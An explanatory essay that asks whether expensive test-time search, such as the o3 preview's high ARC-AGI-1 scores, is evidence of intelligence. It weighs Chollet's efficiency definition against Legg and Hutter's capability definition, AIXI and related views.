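# Does expensive brute-force search at test time count as evidence of intelligence?

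## The o3 test and what the dispute is about

Some AI systems reach high scores on hard tests by using a great deal of computing on each question, in the extreme case making thousands of attempts at a single puzzle. Researchers disagree about whether such a score is evidence of intelligence. Some hold that intelligence is how few resources a system needs to acquire or use an ability (the efficiency view), so they treat scores that took a lot of computing as weak evidence. Others hold that intelligence is what a system can do, regardless of the resources it uses (the capability view).

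The dispute centres on a test of o3, a model that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced on 20 December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a puzzle test for AI systems, tested a preview version and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The preview scored 75.7% with a fairly small amount of computing per puzzle. With about 170 times as much, it scored 87.5%, at a price that now works out at $4,560 a puzzle. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%.

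### What the puzzles ask for

The test is ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted puzzles that nobody could prepare for and that ordinary people could do without special knowledge. The solver gets a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output each time, and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. Then it applies the rule to a new input. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has an example small enough to print whole, with a digit for each colour and 0 for the background:

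```
Example 1     Example 2     Example 3     Test

1 0    1 1    0 0    4 4    0 0    6 6    0 0    ? ?
0 0    1 1    4 0    4 4    6 0    6 6    0 8    ? ?
```

The rule is to fill the grid with the one colour in it, so the answer is four 8s. Most real puzzles are much bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours, and every cell of the answer has to be right. The solver gets two guesses.

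Even in this toy task, the examples don't fully determine the rule. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three, so "fill the grid with whatever colour is in the left column" fits them. But that rule fails on the test grid, where the 8 is on the right. A solver can throw out most bad rules by checking them against the examples, but a rule that passes may still be wrong.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and two hidden sets of 100. The scores above come from the hidden set that ARC Prize labels "semi-private". According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page, the foundation added this set in mid-2024 to test closed models, which outsiders can only use over the internet. Testing such a model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers, so the foundation keeps its fully private set for competitions that run offline.

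### Tokens, samples and a vote

o3 produces text one token at a time, a token being about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge by the token. Earlier chat models answered more or less at once. The o-series models first write out a long chain of reasoning and answer at the end of it. The computing that a trained model spends on a question in this way is test-time compute, as opposed to the computing that went into training it.

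Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published the day after the announcement, compares o3 with older machines by when they do their computing. A network that recognises handwritten characters takes a lot of computing to train and very little to use. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had no training and did an enormous amount of computing during play. o3 needs a lot of computing both to train and to use.

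A model can use more compute at test time by making each attempt longer or by making more attempts. The December test varied the number of attempts. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the preview with 6 samples (complete attempts) per puzzle and then with 1,024. OpenAI has not spelled out how the samples were generated or combined. Mitchell's understanding is that they were independent queries with the same prompt and that the most frequent answer was chosen.

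Test-time search means producing many candidate answers to one question and choosing one. A majority vote picks the right answer only if that answer is also the most common. In mathematics, a proof checker can pick out one correct proof among a thousand bad ones, but ARC puzzles offer no such checker for the final grid.

### The two scores

These are ARC Prize's figures for the 100 semi-private puzzles, at the prices the foundation now shows:

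| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

Dividing the tokens by the samples gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both rows, or some 42,000 words, the length of a short novel. The larger run made many more attempts, totaling about 57 million tokens per puzzle, but they were about the same length and, as far as one can tell from the totals, the same in kind.

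The extra computing was very expensive and won back 11.8 of the 24.3 points that the smaller run had missed, or roughly a point and a half for every doubling of computing. The larger run scored 91.5% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and ARC Prize described the ones it missed as straightforward for humans.

ARC Prize had paid people to solve these puzzles and put the going rate at about $5 a puzzle, so the smaller run cost five times as much as a person and the larger one about 900 times as much. The $5 figure somewhat understates what people cost. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the harder successor test, ARC-AGI-2, it reported $17 a puzzle for its human testers, because it had also paid them to turn up. Even at $17, the larger run cost more than 250 times as much.

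The dollar figures for o3 are less certain than the token counts. They come from applying the list price of a later model, o3-pro, to the preview's tokens. Other estimates of the same run go as high as $20,000 a puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 300 of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. That is a legitimate use of a training set, but it limits what can be concluded from the scores, because ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training and could not say how much it contributed to the result.

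The other problem is that OpenAI never released the preview as a product. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model with less test-time compute, and it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports. OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC puzzles, but too much else changed at the same time to attribute the drop in score to the missing training.

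### Blind enumeration and guided search

People who dismiss the larger run tend to call it brute force. In the strict sense, brute-force search means trying candidates with little or no guidance about which are likely to be right. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, contrasted this with school algebra in their 1975 Turing Award lecture (Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*). One way to solve 3X + 4 = X + 10 is to substitute numbers until one works. Another is to subtract X and then 4 from both sides and divide by 2, which gives X = 3. Both methods generate expressions and move towards one that passes a test, but the first makes no use of what the equation shows about where the answer lies.

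This hardly matters on small problems but is decisive on large ones, because a problem with B choices at each step and a solution D steps away has B to the power D possible paths.

Searching through every possible output grid is hopeless in ARC, since a 30 by 30 grid in ten colours has 10^900 possible fillings. Searching through rules is much more promising. Pfister and Jud (2025) point out in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that a small stock of basic operations, such as recolouring and mirroring, is enough to build the rules, and that a program can test each combination on the example pairs. With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three, which a computer can test easily, but 10^16 chains of eight, which are far harder to search. Blind search can therefore do well on puzzles with short rules and still fail on the rest.

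o3 is not blind in this sense. A trained model writes each step of a sample, and training has shaped which steps are likely. But if Mitchell has the procedure right, no sample profits from the failure of another: attempt number 900 starts from exactly where attempt number 1 did. The search would then have guidance inside each sample and none between them. Whether that deserves the name brute force is a quarrel of its own. The essay *Brute intelligence* suggests a term for something in between, where an AI agent forms dozens or hundreds of educated guesses and tests them.

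Newell and Simon thought that a system exercises its intelligence on a problem by searching, but that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. They cited chess, where programs of the time built search trees that could reach a million branches or more, while grandmasters played better and seldom looked at more than a hundred. They concluded that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, lies in choosing well what to do next.

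### Exercising intelligence and giving evidence of it

The title question contains two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the run was an exercise of intelligence, which is about how the system got from puzzle to answer. The second is whether the score is evidence that the system has intelligence, which is about what an observer may conclude from the result.

A thief who opens a three-digit combination lock by working through the numbers from 000 to 999 uses hardly any intelligence. The open lock is no evidence of intelligence in that case, because anyone with twenty minutes could have opened it the same way. If he instead works out that the owner used a birthday, he uses some intelligence. An observer who finds the lock open the next morning cannot tell which method he used without knowing how many combinations he tried.

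The same point in terms of probability: a score supports the claim that a system is intelligent to the extent that the score is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(score | intelligent) / P(score | not intelligent).

A bigger budget for blind trials raises the denominator of this fraction. Once blind trials are sure to succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 1, and the score is not evidence of intelligence. So even someone who thinks cost has no place in the *definition* of intelligence has a reason to ask about it, because it is a clue to how the answer was produced.

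Chollet and colleagues report that entrants to the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 competition, mostly using brute-force program search, together solved 49% of the fully private set. A score of 40% from expensive search would therefore be weak evidence of intelligence. The preview's 75.7% is harder to attribute to brute force, and it took only six samples per puzzle. The preview's training on 300 public puzzles also weakens the evidence, because it may account for some of the score, but it doesn't rule out that the preview used an intelligent process to solve new puzzles.

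### Where the two views part

The efficiency view holds that intelligence means finding the solution "efficiently, not exhaustively", in ARC Prize's 2025 words. On this view, a person who matches the preview's score for $5 a puzzle shows far more intelligence than the preview does, and the preview's rise from 75.7% to 87.5% shows hardly any, since only the budget grew. Pfister and Jud go further and attribute the whole score to knowledge and computing power, which together make an effective search possible.

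The classic statement of the capability view is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this view, the preview's ability to solve seven in eight puzzles it had not met before, which earlier language models could not do, is evidence of intelligence whatever it cost. The larger run is also the better measurement on this view, because it comes closer to the limit of what the system can do.

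The camps are not as clearly divided as this suggests. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, yet ARC Prize's December report called o3 a genuine breakthrough, while denying that it was artificial general intelligence.

Part of the disagreement is over what the extra samples did. If the preview already tended towards the right answer and the vote only made that visible, the larger run uncovered an ability, but if the right answer was a rare accident among many tries, it is hard to credit the model with that ability. A related question is how much of the o3 score came from the number of attempts and how much from how well the model chose what to try.

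The dispute is also about which resources to count. The 2019 definition covers prior knowledge and experience but not money. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the third generation of the test, lists data, time, computing and risk as resources, then combines them into one number, the moves a system needs in an unfamiliar environment. The choice of resource matters in the December figures, where the larger run cost about 170 times as much as the smaller one but took only about ten times as long.

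Prices also fall, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports a 390-fold drop in cost from o3 to OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 Pro. Anyone who judges intelligence by efficiency, and measures efficiency in dollars, has to count that drop as an enormous gain in intelligence even if the score stays the same, while someone on the capability side would say that a system that solves the same puzzles for less is no more intelligent.

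## The efficiency view: intelligence is how little a system needs

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the fullest statement of the efficiency view, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skill over some range of tasks. This definition has little to do with computing or money. Chollet measures learning instead of skill because enough training games, or enough hand-written chess knowledge, will make a program as good at chess as its developer likes without making it any better at learning something else. When a person plays chess well, people infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program doesn't justify that inference, since the general ability may have been its programmers'.

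### The parts of the definition

Chollet distinguishes a system that learns from the programs it produces. A *task* generates situations, scores the responses to them and gives feedback. A *skill program* turns situations into responses, and an *intelligent system* produces skill programs. In an ARC puzzle, the intelligent system is the solver who studies the example grids, and the skill program is the solver's rule in a form that can run on a new grid. Chollet attributes intelligence only to the solver and describes the rule as more or less skilled.

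The system learns in a training phase. It writes a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the task returns a score and feedback. The system then updates itself and writes a new program. When training ends, the last program runs on new situations without further help from the system. The program's skill is its average result on these situations, and it counts as a solution if its skill exceeds the task's threshold.

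The other quantities are amounts of information. Chollet measures them with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A very short program can print a million 7s, but printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits themselves. If the program is given a second string as input, the reduction in its shortest possible length measures how much information the second string contains about the first. Chollet applies this to the shortest skill program that solves the task and expresses each quantity as a fraction of that program's length.

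*Priors* are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch and 800 bits for someone who already has the system, the priors are 0.2. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to the priors, so having memorised an encyclopedia barely lowers a system's score on a grid puzzle.

*Experience* is the relevant, new information that the system receives during training, so noise and repetitions of what it has already learned don't count. In Chollet's example, a fast learner needs only the first ten steps of a course, while a slow learner needs a hundred. The fast learner's experience is those ten steps, even if it goes through the rest.

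*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution still missing once you have both the untrained system and the simplest program that gets all the training data right. Chollet illustrates it with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", so the simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true. That rule fails on a new point, −0.1, which is also true. A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, although the program is longer. If the simplest rule had also worked for the new point, the difficulty would have been zero.

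In schematic form, each task contributes

intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full formula takes the expected value of this over the courses of training the system might go through, weights each task by how much the evaluator cares about it, and averages over the tasks in the chosen range.

### What the formula leaves out

Suppose systems A and B both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.8. A starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.1, while B starts with priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.6.

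A: 1 × 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4

B: 1 × 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1

A is four times as intelligent on this task, because it got to the same place on a quarter of the information.

Prior knowledge can lower a system's score both by increasing the denominator and by limiting the difficulty. Difficulty is the part of the solution that is still missing, so it can't be more than 1 minus the priors. A system C with priors of 0.5 and experience of 0.3 has the same denominator as B, 0.8, but its difficulty is at most 0.5, so it scores at most 0.625.

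If A and B each used 172 times as much computing, the ratio between the two o3 runs, A would still score 4 and B would still score 1. The formula has no term for computing, and its terms don't account for computing indirectly either, because algorithmic complexity measures the length of a program, not how long it runs.

Under the 2019 definition, the extra search in the expensive o3 run doesn't count against it. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, while the model's prior knowledge stayed almost unchanged and it saw the same handful of example grids. Other things being equal, the formula therefore makes the larger run about 16% more intelligent than the smaller one. The definition does offer grounds for marking o3 down because of its training, which included 300 public ARC puzzles. Nobody knows how much of the solution to a hidden puzzle the model already contained.

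It also can't be calculated, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity, or even approximate it to within a fixed error, as the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). He also shows that the ratios depend on the programming language used to measure the lengths. Suppose the missing part of a task's solution is 1 bit long and the whole solution is 100 bits, so the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where everything takes a million more bits to write, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or nearly 1. Gurevich concludes that the formalism is an inspiration for Chollet's approach but not really its foundation. He accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

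Chollet might not object, since he wrote that he wasn't offering the one true definition and wanted to give researchers something to aim at. Still, no one has used his formula to rank two real systems. It does specify which factors are supposed to matter, and computing isn't one of them.

### From information to dollars

Right after the formula, Chollet listed kinds of efficiency that it leaves out but that could be added, namely the computing needed to run a skill program, the computing needed to produce it, time, energy and risk. He suggested that the computing used by skill programs might matter where training data is plentiful and running the model is expensive, which is a fair description of o3. In 2019 he thought information was the most useful thing to count, and he noted that saving information often saves energy and reduces risk.

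He mentions a penalty term as one way to add these, but someone has to set the size of the penalty. Suppose A uses 172 times as much computing as B, which is about 7.4 doublings. With a penalty of 0.1 per doubling, A drops from 4 to 3.3, still far ahead of B's 1. With a penalty of 0.5, A drops to 0.3, below B. The theory gives no reason to prefer either penalty.

In its December 2024 report on the o3 preview, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that it would require a cost figure with every result, because the same system could now run on very different budgets. It described cost as a first proxy for efficiency and left open what the right metric would be. Its public leaderboard already limited each entry to $10,000 of computing. The o3 preview run that scored 75.7% qualified for first place under that rule, but the run that scored 87.5% did not, because it cost $456,000 in all.

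By March 2025, ARC Prize had made cost part of its definition of intelligence. In its ARC-AGI-2 announcement, under the heading "Intelligence Is Not Just Capability", it wrote that a defining component of intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires *and deploys* its abilities. Including deployment was new, because the 2019 formula doesn't penalize a finished skill program for being slow or expensive to run.

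The foundation has since moved part of the way back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) distinguishes cost efficiency from action efficiency, which is how few moves a system needs in an unfamiliar environment. It presents action efficiency as a measure of how much experience the system required, which is close to the experience term of 2019. The report also defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

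### Are the reasons for counting cost any good?

ARC Prize has given several reasons, and they vary in strength.

According to the December 2024 argument, a score that depends on a system's budget is incomplete without that budget, like a running time without a distance. This seems right whatever one's theory of intelligence, but it only supports reporting the cost. It doesn't show that a cheaper system with the same score is more intelligent.

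Another reason is that cost is the quantity most directly comparable between people and machines, though neither's cost is very stable. The human figure of $17 a puzzle depends on the fee needed to get people to turn up, which was $115 to $150, and even then 30% of those who registered never came. The foundation believes the true human figure is between $2 and $5. On the machine side, the launch post for ARC-AGI-2 priced the smaller o3 run at $200 a puzzle. The foundation now prices the same run, with the same number of tokens, at $26 because it has switched to a later price list. Depending on which of these figures one uses, the smaller run cost anywhere from one and a half times to a hundred times as much as a person. The comparison is still good enough to show that the larger run was far more expensive than a person, by a factor of hundreds on almost any reckoning, but it is too imprecise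 to be much use in closer cases.

The efficiency view's most direct argument against brute force is that exhaustive search could solve every ARC puzzle, given unlimited time and resources, and that this wouldn't be true intelligence. The 2020 competition gives this worry some support. Simple program search could solve about half of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues think such puzzles reward computing power over better ideas. They responded by changing the test. They kept every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved out of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets, and designed the new puzzles to need several interacting rules. The winning program of 2020 scores 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2, where the researchers treat anything under 5% as noise. So changing the test can do a lot against brute force that uses little compute, without making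 cost part of the definition of intelligence.

Chollet's 2019 definition may not need amending to handle brute-force search. By his definitions, a system that runs through all possible programs and keeps the simplest one that fits the examples can do well only on tasks whose generalization difficulty is zero. That difficulty is in the numerator of his formula for intelligence, so the system's intelligence is zero however many tasks it solves. If its designer gives it useful ready-made operations to search through, those count as priors and lower the score.

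But a different searcher can succeed where the simplest rule fails. It finds every rule that fits the examples and takes a weighted vote on the answer, with shorter rules counting for more. It starts with almost no knowledge and sees only the examples, so the formula would give it an enormous score if someone could build a big enough computer to run it. Anyone who thinks this searcher isn't intelligent needs something like ARC Prize's cost clause to justify that. Someone who holds the capability view would probably call it extremely intelligent but completely impractical.

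People who share ARC Prize's intuition can still question its metric, because the argument is about exhaustive search and the metric is dollars. The cost of a search also depends on how hard the problem is, so a well-guided search can be expensive and a blind one cheap. A large bill is therefore a reason to suspect blind search, but not proof that the search was blind.

### Other definitions with a budget in them

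Newell and Simon made limited resources part of intelligence before Chollet did. Their 1976 account of general intelligent action required it to occur within some limits of speed and complexity. Later definitions use resource limits in quite different ways.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed in 2008 that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning getting the outcomes one wants on many kinds of problem while using few resources. He measures an outcome by its rarity. If only one in 2^40 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a mind achieved, the mind has done 40 bits of optimization. He initially suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

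He soon decided against the division. In *economic definition of intelligence* (2008), a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he compares a mind that gets 40 bits out of a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits out of two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thinks the 80-bit mind is probably much better designed. A blind guesser that needed one operation per guess would take around 2^40 guesses, or about a trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, so the 40-bit mind may be no better than guessing. The guesser would need about a trillion trillion guesses to hit an 80-bit target, which the other mind hits with two trillion operations.

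Yudkowsky settles for a comparison instead of a numerical score. He calls one mind more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources, which leaves many pairs unranked. The two o3 runs are such a pair, since one scored higher and the other used fewer resources. He still counts resources because natural selection would otherwise look brilliant. It has produced better designs than human engineers have, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by his estimate, 10^44 experiments. He expects that engineers given the same time and number of experiments would do far better.

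In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes it as a system's ability to achieve its goals under those conditions, and calls this the experience-driven form of adaptation. He reasons that every real system has finite hardware, with limited storage and speed, so a definition that assumes otherwise describes nothing that exists. A sorting program has all the knowledge and time its job requires, and most people don't call it intelligent. Wang also notes that in commercial use "intelligent" often just means "more powerful", and he excludes that usage from the core meaning.

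Wang's definition doesn't make a cheap system more intelligent than an expensive one. The larger o3 run still had too few resources to try every possible grid, so its price doesn't disqualify it. If the definition counts against the run, it does so because it requires adaptation. Wang points out that people's solutions to the same problem change as they learn. If the 1,024 samples were independent, as Mitchell understood them to be, o3 didn't learn from one sample to the next.

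Some of Wang's readers think he discounts results too much. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of his definition but suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, because that is closer to how people use the word "intelligence" about animals and human experts.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) give the psychometric version of the idea in *Measuring universal intelligence*, which tries to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a test that someone could run. A tester can stop their "anytime" test at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more precise with more time. They want the test to work for both very slow and very fast systems. They don't take a side on whether speed should count, and define two tests that include time and two that leave it out. These definitions limit what a system may use, but they set different limits, and only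 ARC Prize's is stated in money.

### The best case for the view

The best argument for caring about efficiency, as far as the evidence here goes, is that it determines how much a system gains from more resources. Search problems grow exponentially with the number of steps to a solution. If a searcher has to consider 100 operations at every step, multiplying its computing by 172 lets it search about one step deeper. If good guidance narrows the choice to two plausible operations per step, the same increase lets it search seven steps deeper.

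So two systems may have the same score on short puzzles when one has nearly reached its limit and the other could solve much longer ones. The amount of search each needed shows the difference. This also explains why it seems wrong to be impressed when a machine solves a puzzle by trying everything, since that success is little evidence that it can solve a slightly longer one. The argument assumes that the guidance holds up on longer problems, which one has to check case by case.

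Efficiency also matters in practice, because a system outside a test often can't try a thousand times. Chollet lists risk among the things one might want to minimise, because gaining experience can be dangerous, and a system that learns from few trials makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

Someone on the capability side can still accept all of this. In the argument from exponential growth, efficiency is valuable because it helps a system solve harder problems. That makes efficiency a very good predictor of ability, and perhaps its main cause, but it doesn't show that "intelligence" means efficiency. That conclusion also requires the intuition about the enormous voting searcher or the one about natural selection, and not everyone shares those intuitions.

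### The frugal but weak system

Any measure that divides results by resources can give high scores to systems that achieve little but use almost nothing. The yearly ARC Prize competition allows entrants roughly $50 of computing per submission, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's round, gives the best result as 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle, or 120 percentage points per dollar. The average human tester scored 60% at $17 a puzzle, or 3.5 points per dollar. Even at $2 a puzzle, the bottom of ARC Prize's range for what people really cost, a human gets only 30 points per dollar. By this measure, the contest program is at least four times as intelligent as the average person, even though it fails about three in four puzzles.

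ARC Prize's leaderboard shows score and cost on separate axes instead of ranking systems by points per dollar, presumably for this reason. But the 2019 formula can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one system scores 4 on each of a quarter of the tasks and fails the rest, while another solves every task but scores only 0.5 on each because it needs more practice. Their averages are 1 and 0.5, so the formula rates the first system as twice as intelligent even though it fails most of the tasks.

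Chollet answers this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* by setting conditions for a fair comparison. Both systems must be able to learn the same range of tasks, they should start from similar prior knowledge, and the evaluator must fix a threshold of skill that both can reach. The evaluator compares how much experience each system needed to reach that threshold only if these conditions are met. The system that fails three quarters of the tasks doesn't meet the conditions, so it can't be ranked against the other.

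This is a good answer, but it means that efficiency can only rank systems that are already capable enough, and someone has to decide what "enough" is. The foundation set the bar for the contest's $700,000 grand prize at 85%, to be reached within the computing limit. The 24% program clearly falls short. So does the average human tester, at 60%, although a panel of testers scores 100%, with at least two of them solving each puzzle. With a bar of 20%, the program and the average tester would both qualify, and the program would win on cost.

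How the o3 runs compare also depends on the passing score. At 75% on ARC-AGI-1, both runs pass and the smaller one is far more efficient. At 85%, the smaller run fails, so the larger run can only be compared with people who reach that score, and they do so for a few dollars a puzzle.

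## The capability view: intelligence is what a system can do

Many psychologists' definitions of intelligence mention some kind of success. Legg and Hutter surveyed these definitions for *Universal Intelligence* and kept the recurring idea that an individual is more intelligent the better it achieves its goals in surroundings it doesn't fully know in advance. They summarized this as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that definition into a formula, which is the most exact statement of the capability view.

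### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of an agent π. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. π is the rule that determines the next action from everything that has happened so far, and μ is the rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.

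In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V is at most 1. E contains every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, which covers practically any game, puzzle or job.

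K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. Chollet applies the same measure to the solutions to tasks. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one because it rewards agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

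Suppose there were only three environments, and compare a specialist that is perfect in the most complicated one with a mediocre generalist:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist's total is about 0.001 and the generalist's is 0.078, which is 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, and that acts at random a tenth of the time. So someone who holds the capability view can refuse to call a chess machine generally intelligent because it can only play chess, without mentioning how many positions it searches.

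The weighting is the most disputed part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects weighting them by simplicity. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, the same problem Gurevich found in Chollet's formula. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of language can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines but have no proof. Υ also can't be calculated exactly, because K is uncomputable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test from Υ and note that this is not straightforward.

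### Trying things in the world and trying them in the head

The formula has no term for computation. π is only a rule that maps histories to actions, and the environment does not change while the agent computes. Two agents that always choose the same actions therefore have the same universal intelligence, even if one needs a millisecond per action and the other a century.

Legg and Hutter's measure does penalise some kinds of trial and error. They say that solving a problem in the very long run may take hardly any intelligence, since an agent could get there by trying a vast number of solutions. In one of their toy environments the available reward halves with every turn, so an agent that wastes the first ten turns has only about a thousandth of the total left to win. But an agent loses no reward by working out the right action before it moves, however long it thinks.

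So guesses count against the agent only when it tries them out on the environment. Hutter regards this as one of the main insights of his theory. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) separates efficiency with data, meaning few rounds of interaction, from efficiency with computing time, and Hutter credits this separation with making an elegant theory possible. His example is a coded message that anyone could read if they knew the two prime factors of a public number. Finding the factors takes an enormous amount of computing but no further information, so in his sense the decoding is easy.

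The larger o3 run was expensive, but under Legg and Hutter's definition its search does not lower its score. o3 drew all 1,024 samples before making either of the two guesses the puzzle allowed, so the whole search counts as thinking. If o3 had instead submitted its candidates one at a time until one was right, the wrong ones would have counted as failures.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible Υ is called AIXI, and Hutter had described it before he and Legg wrote down the formula. At each turn it goes through these steps:

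1. It considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far.
2. It weights each of them by simplicity, as in the formula.
3. It works through every sequence of actions it could take and every way the environments could respond, and adds up the expected rewards.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

The first two steps amount to the voting searcher from the discussion of Chollet's formula. AIXI adds planning. It never skips a possibility because it looks unpromising, so it is the extreme case of exhaustive search. It is also the most intelligent agent possible on this definition.

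AIXI's method takes an enormous amount of computation even for tiny problems. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations, plans 20 turns ahead, and considers only environments whose programs are about 20 bits long. There are 4^20 possible futures and around 2^20 programs, so one decision takes about 10^18 calculations. The real AIXI has no limit on program length. Many programs also run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. An algorithm can approach AIXI's choice by running longer, but Hutter points out that nobody could ever be sure it had reached that choice.

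All that computing doesn't make AIXI omniscient. Hutter describes how it would learn chess without knowing the rules. At first it loses every game. It learns which moves are illegal because they end the game badly, then learns to put off defeat, and eventually wins a game by luck or guesses that checkmating the opponent might be good. Only then can it play perfectly, and computing can't replace the games it needs to get there.

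To get an agent that could in principle run, Hutter designed AIXItl, which has a limit t on computing time and a limit l on program length. It first searches all mathematical proofs up to a fixed length for programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward, and drops those longer than l. At each turn it runs every remaining program for t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl carries out the action with the highest estimate. The proofs prevent a useless program from winning with an inflated estimate.

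Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as intelligent, in a sense he defines, as any program within length limit l and time limit t that can justify its choices in this way. AIXItl needs a computing time of about t × 2^l per turn, in addition to the even longer time needed to find the proofs. If l is 100 bits, or about thirteen characters of text, and every program gets one second, a single move could take 10^30 seconds, about three trillion times the age of the universe.

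Blind search can match any clever program of length l if it gets 2^l times as much computing. Hutter accepts this, writing that AIXItl's blind search makes it inferior to human thinking in computing time but not in the quality of its output. Someone on the efficiency side would take the same theorem as proof that intelligence involves more than the quality of output.

### "Superfluous, or wrong"

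Legg and Hutter considered including resource limits in their definition of intelligence. They quote Newell and Simon, Wang and others who mention limits on time or computing, and reply that the addition is "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if limited computing is unavoidable, because every agent then has that limit anyway. It is wrong if the limit could be lifted. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, Legg and Hutter think it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computing.

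They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

The first half of this reply works against a definition that merely mentions limited resources, but not against ARC Prize's position, which is about *how much* of a resource a system uses. Every system has limited resources, but the amounts differ, so a definition can refer to them without being redundant. The rat is the better argument. I suspect most people would agree that the rat and the human are equally intelligent, which is a real problem for anyone who wants to divide ability by resources. But the rat has already matched the human, so the example doesn't help us judge a system that matches another only because it has a thousand times the resources, which is the situation that started the dispute about o3.

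Legg and Hutter consider efficiency important but separate from intelligence. They say a key goal of AI research is to find algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computing, which makes efficiency the ratio of intelligence to computing.

Legg and Hutter's later work gives speed somewhat more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-authored, still uses their 2007 score as its reference point. It describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in less time, say a tenth of it. The time requirement is part of this informal description and not of the score, but a system that took a thousand years would presumably not qualify.

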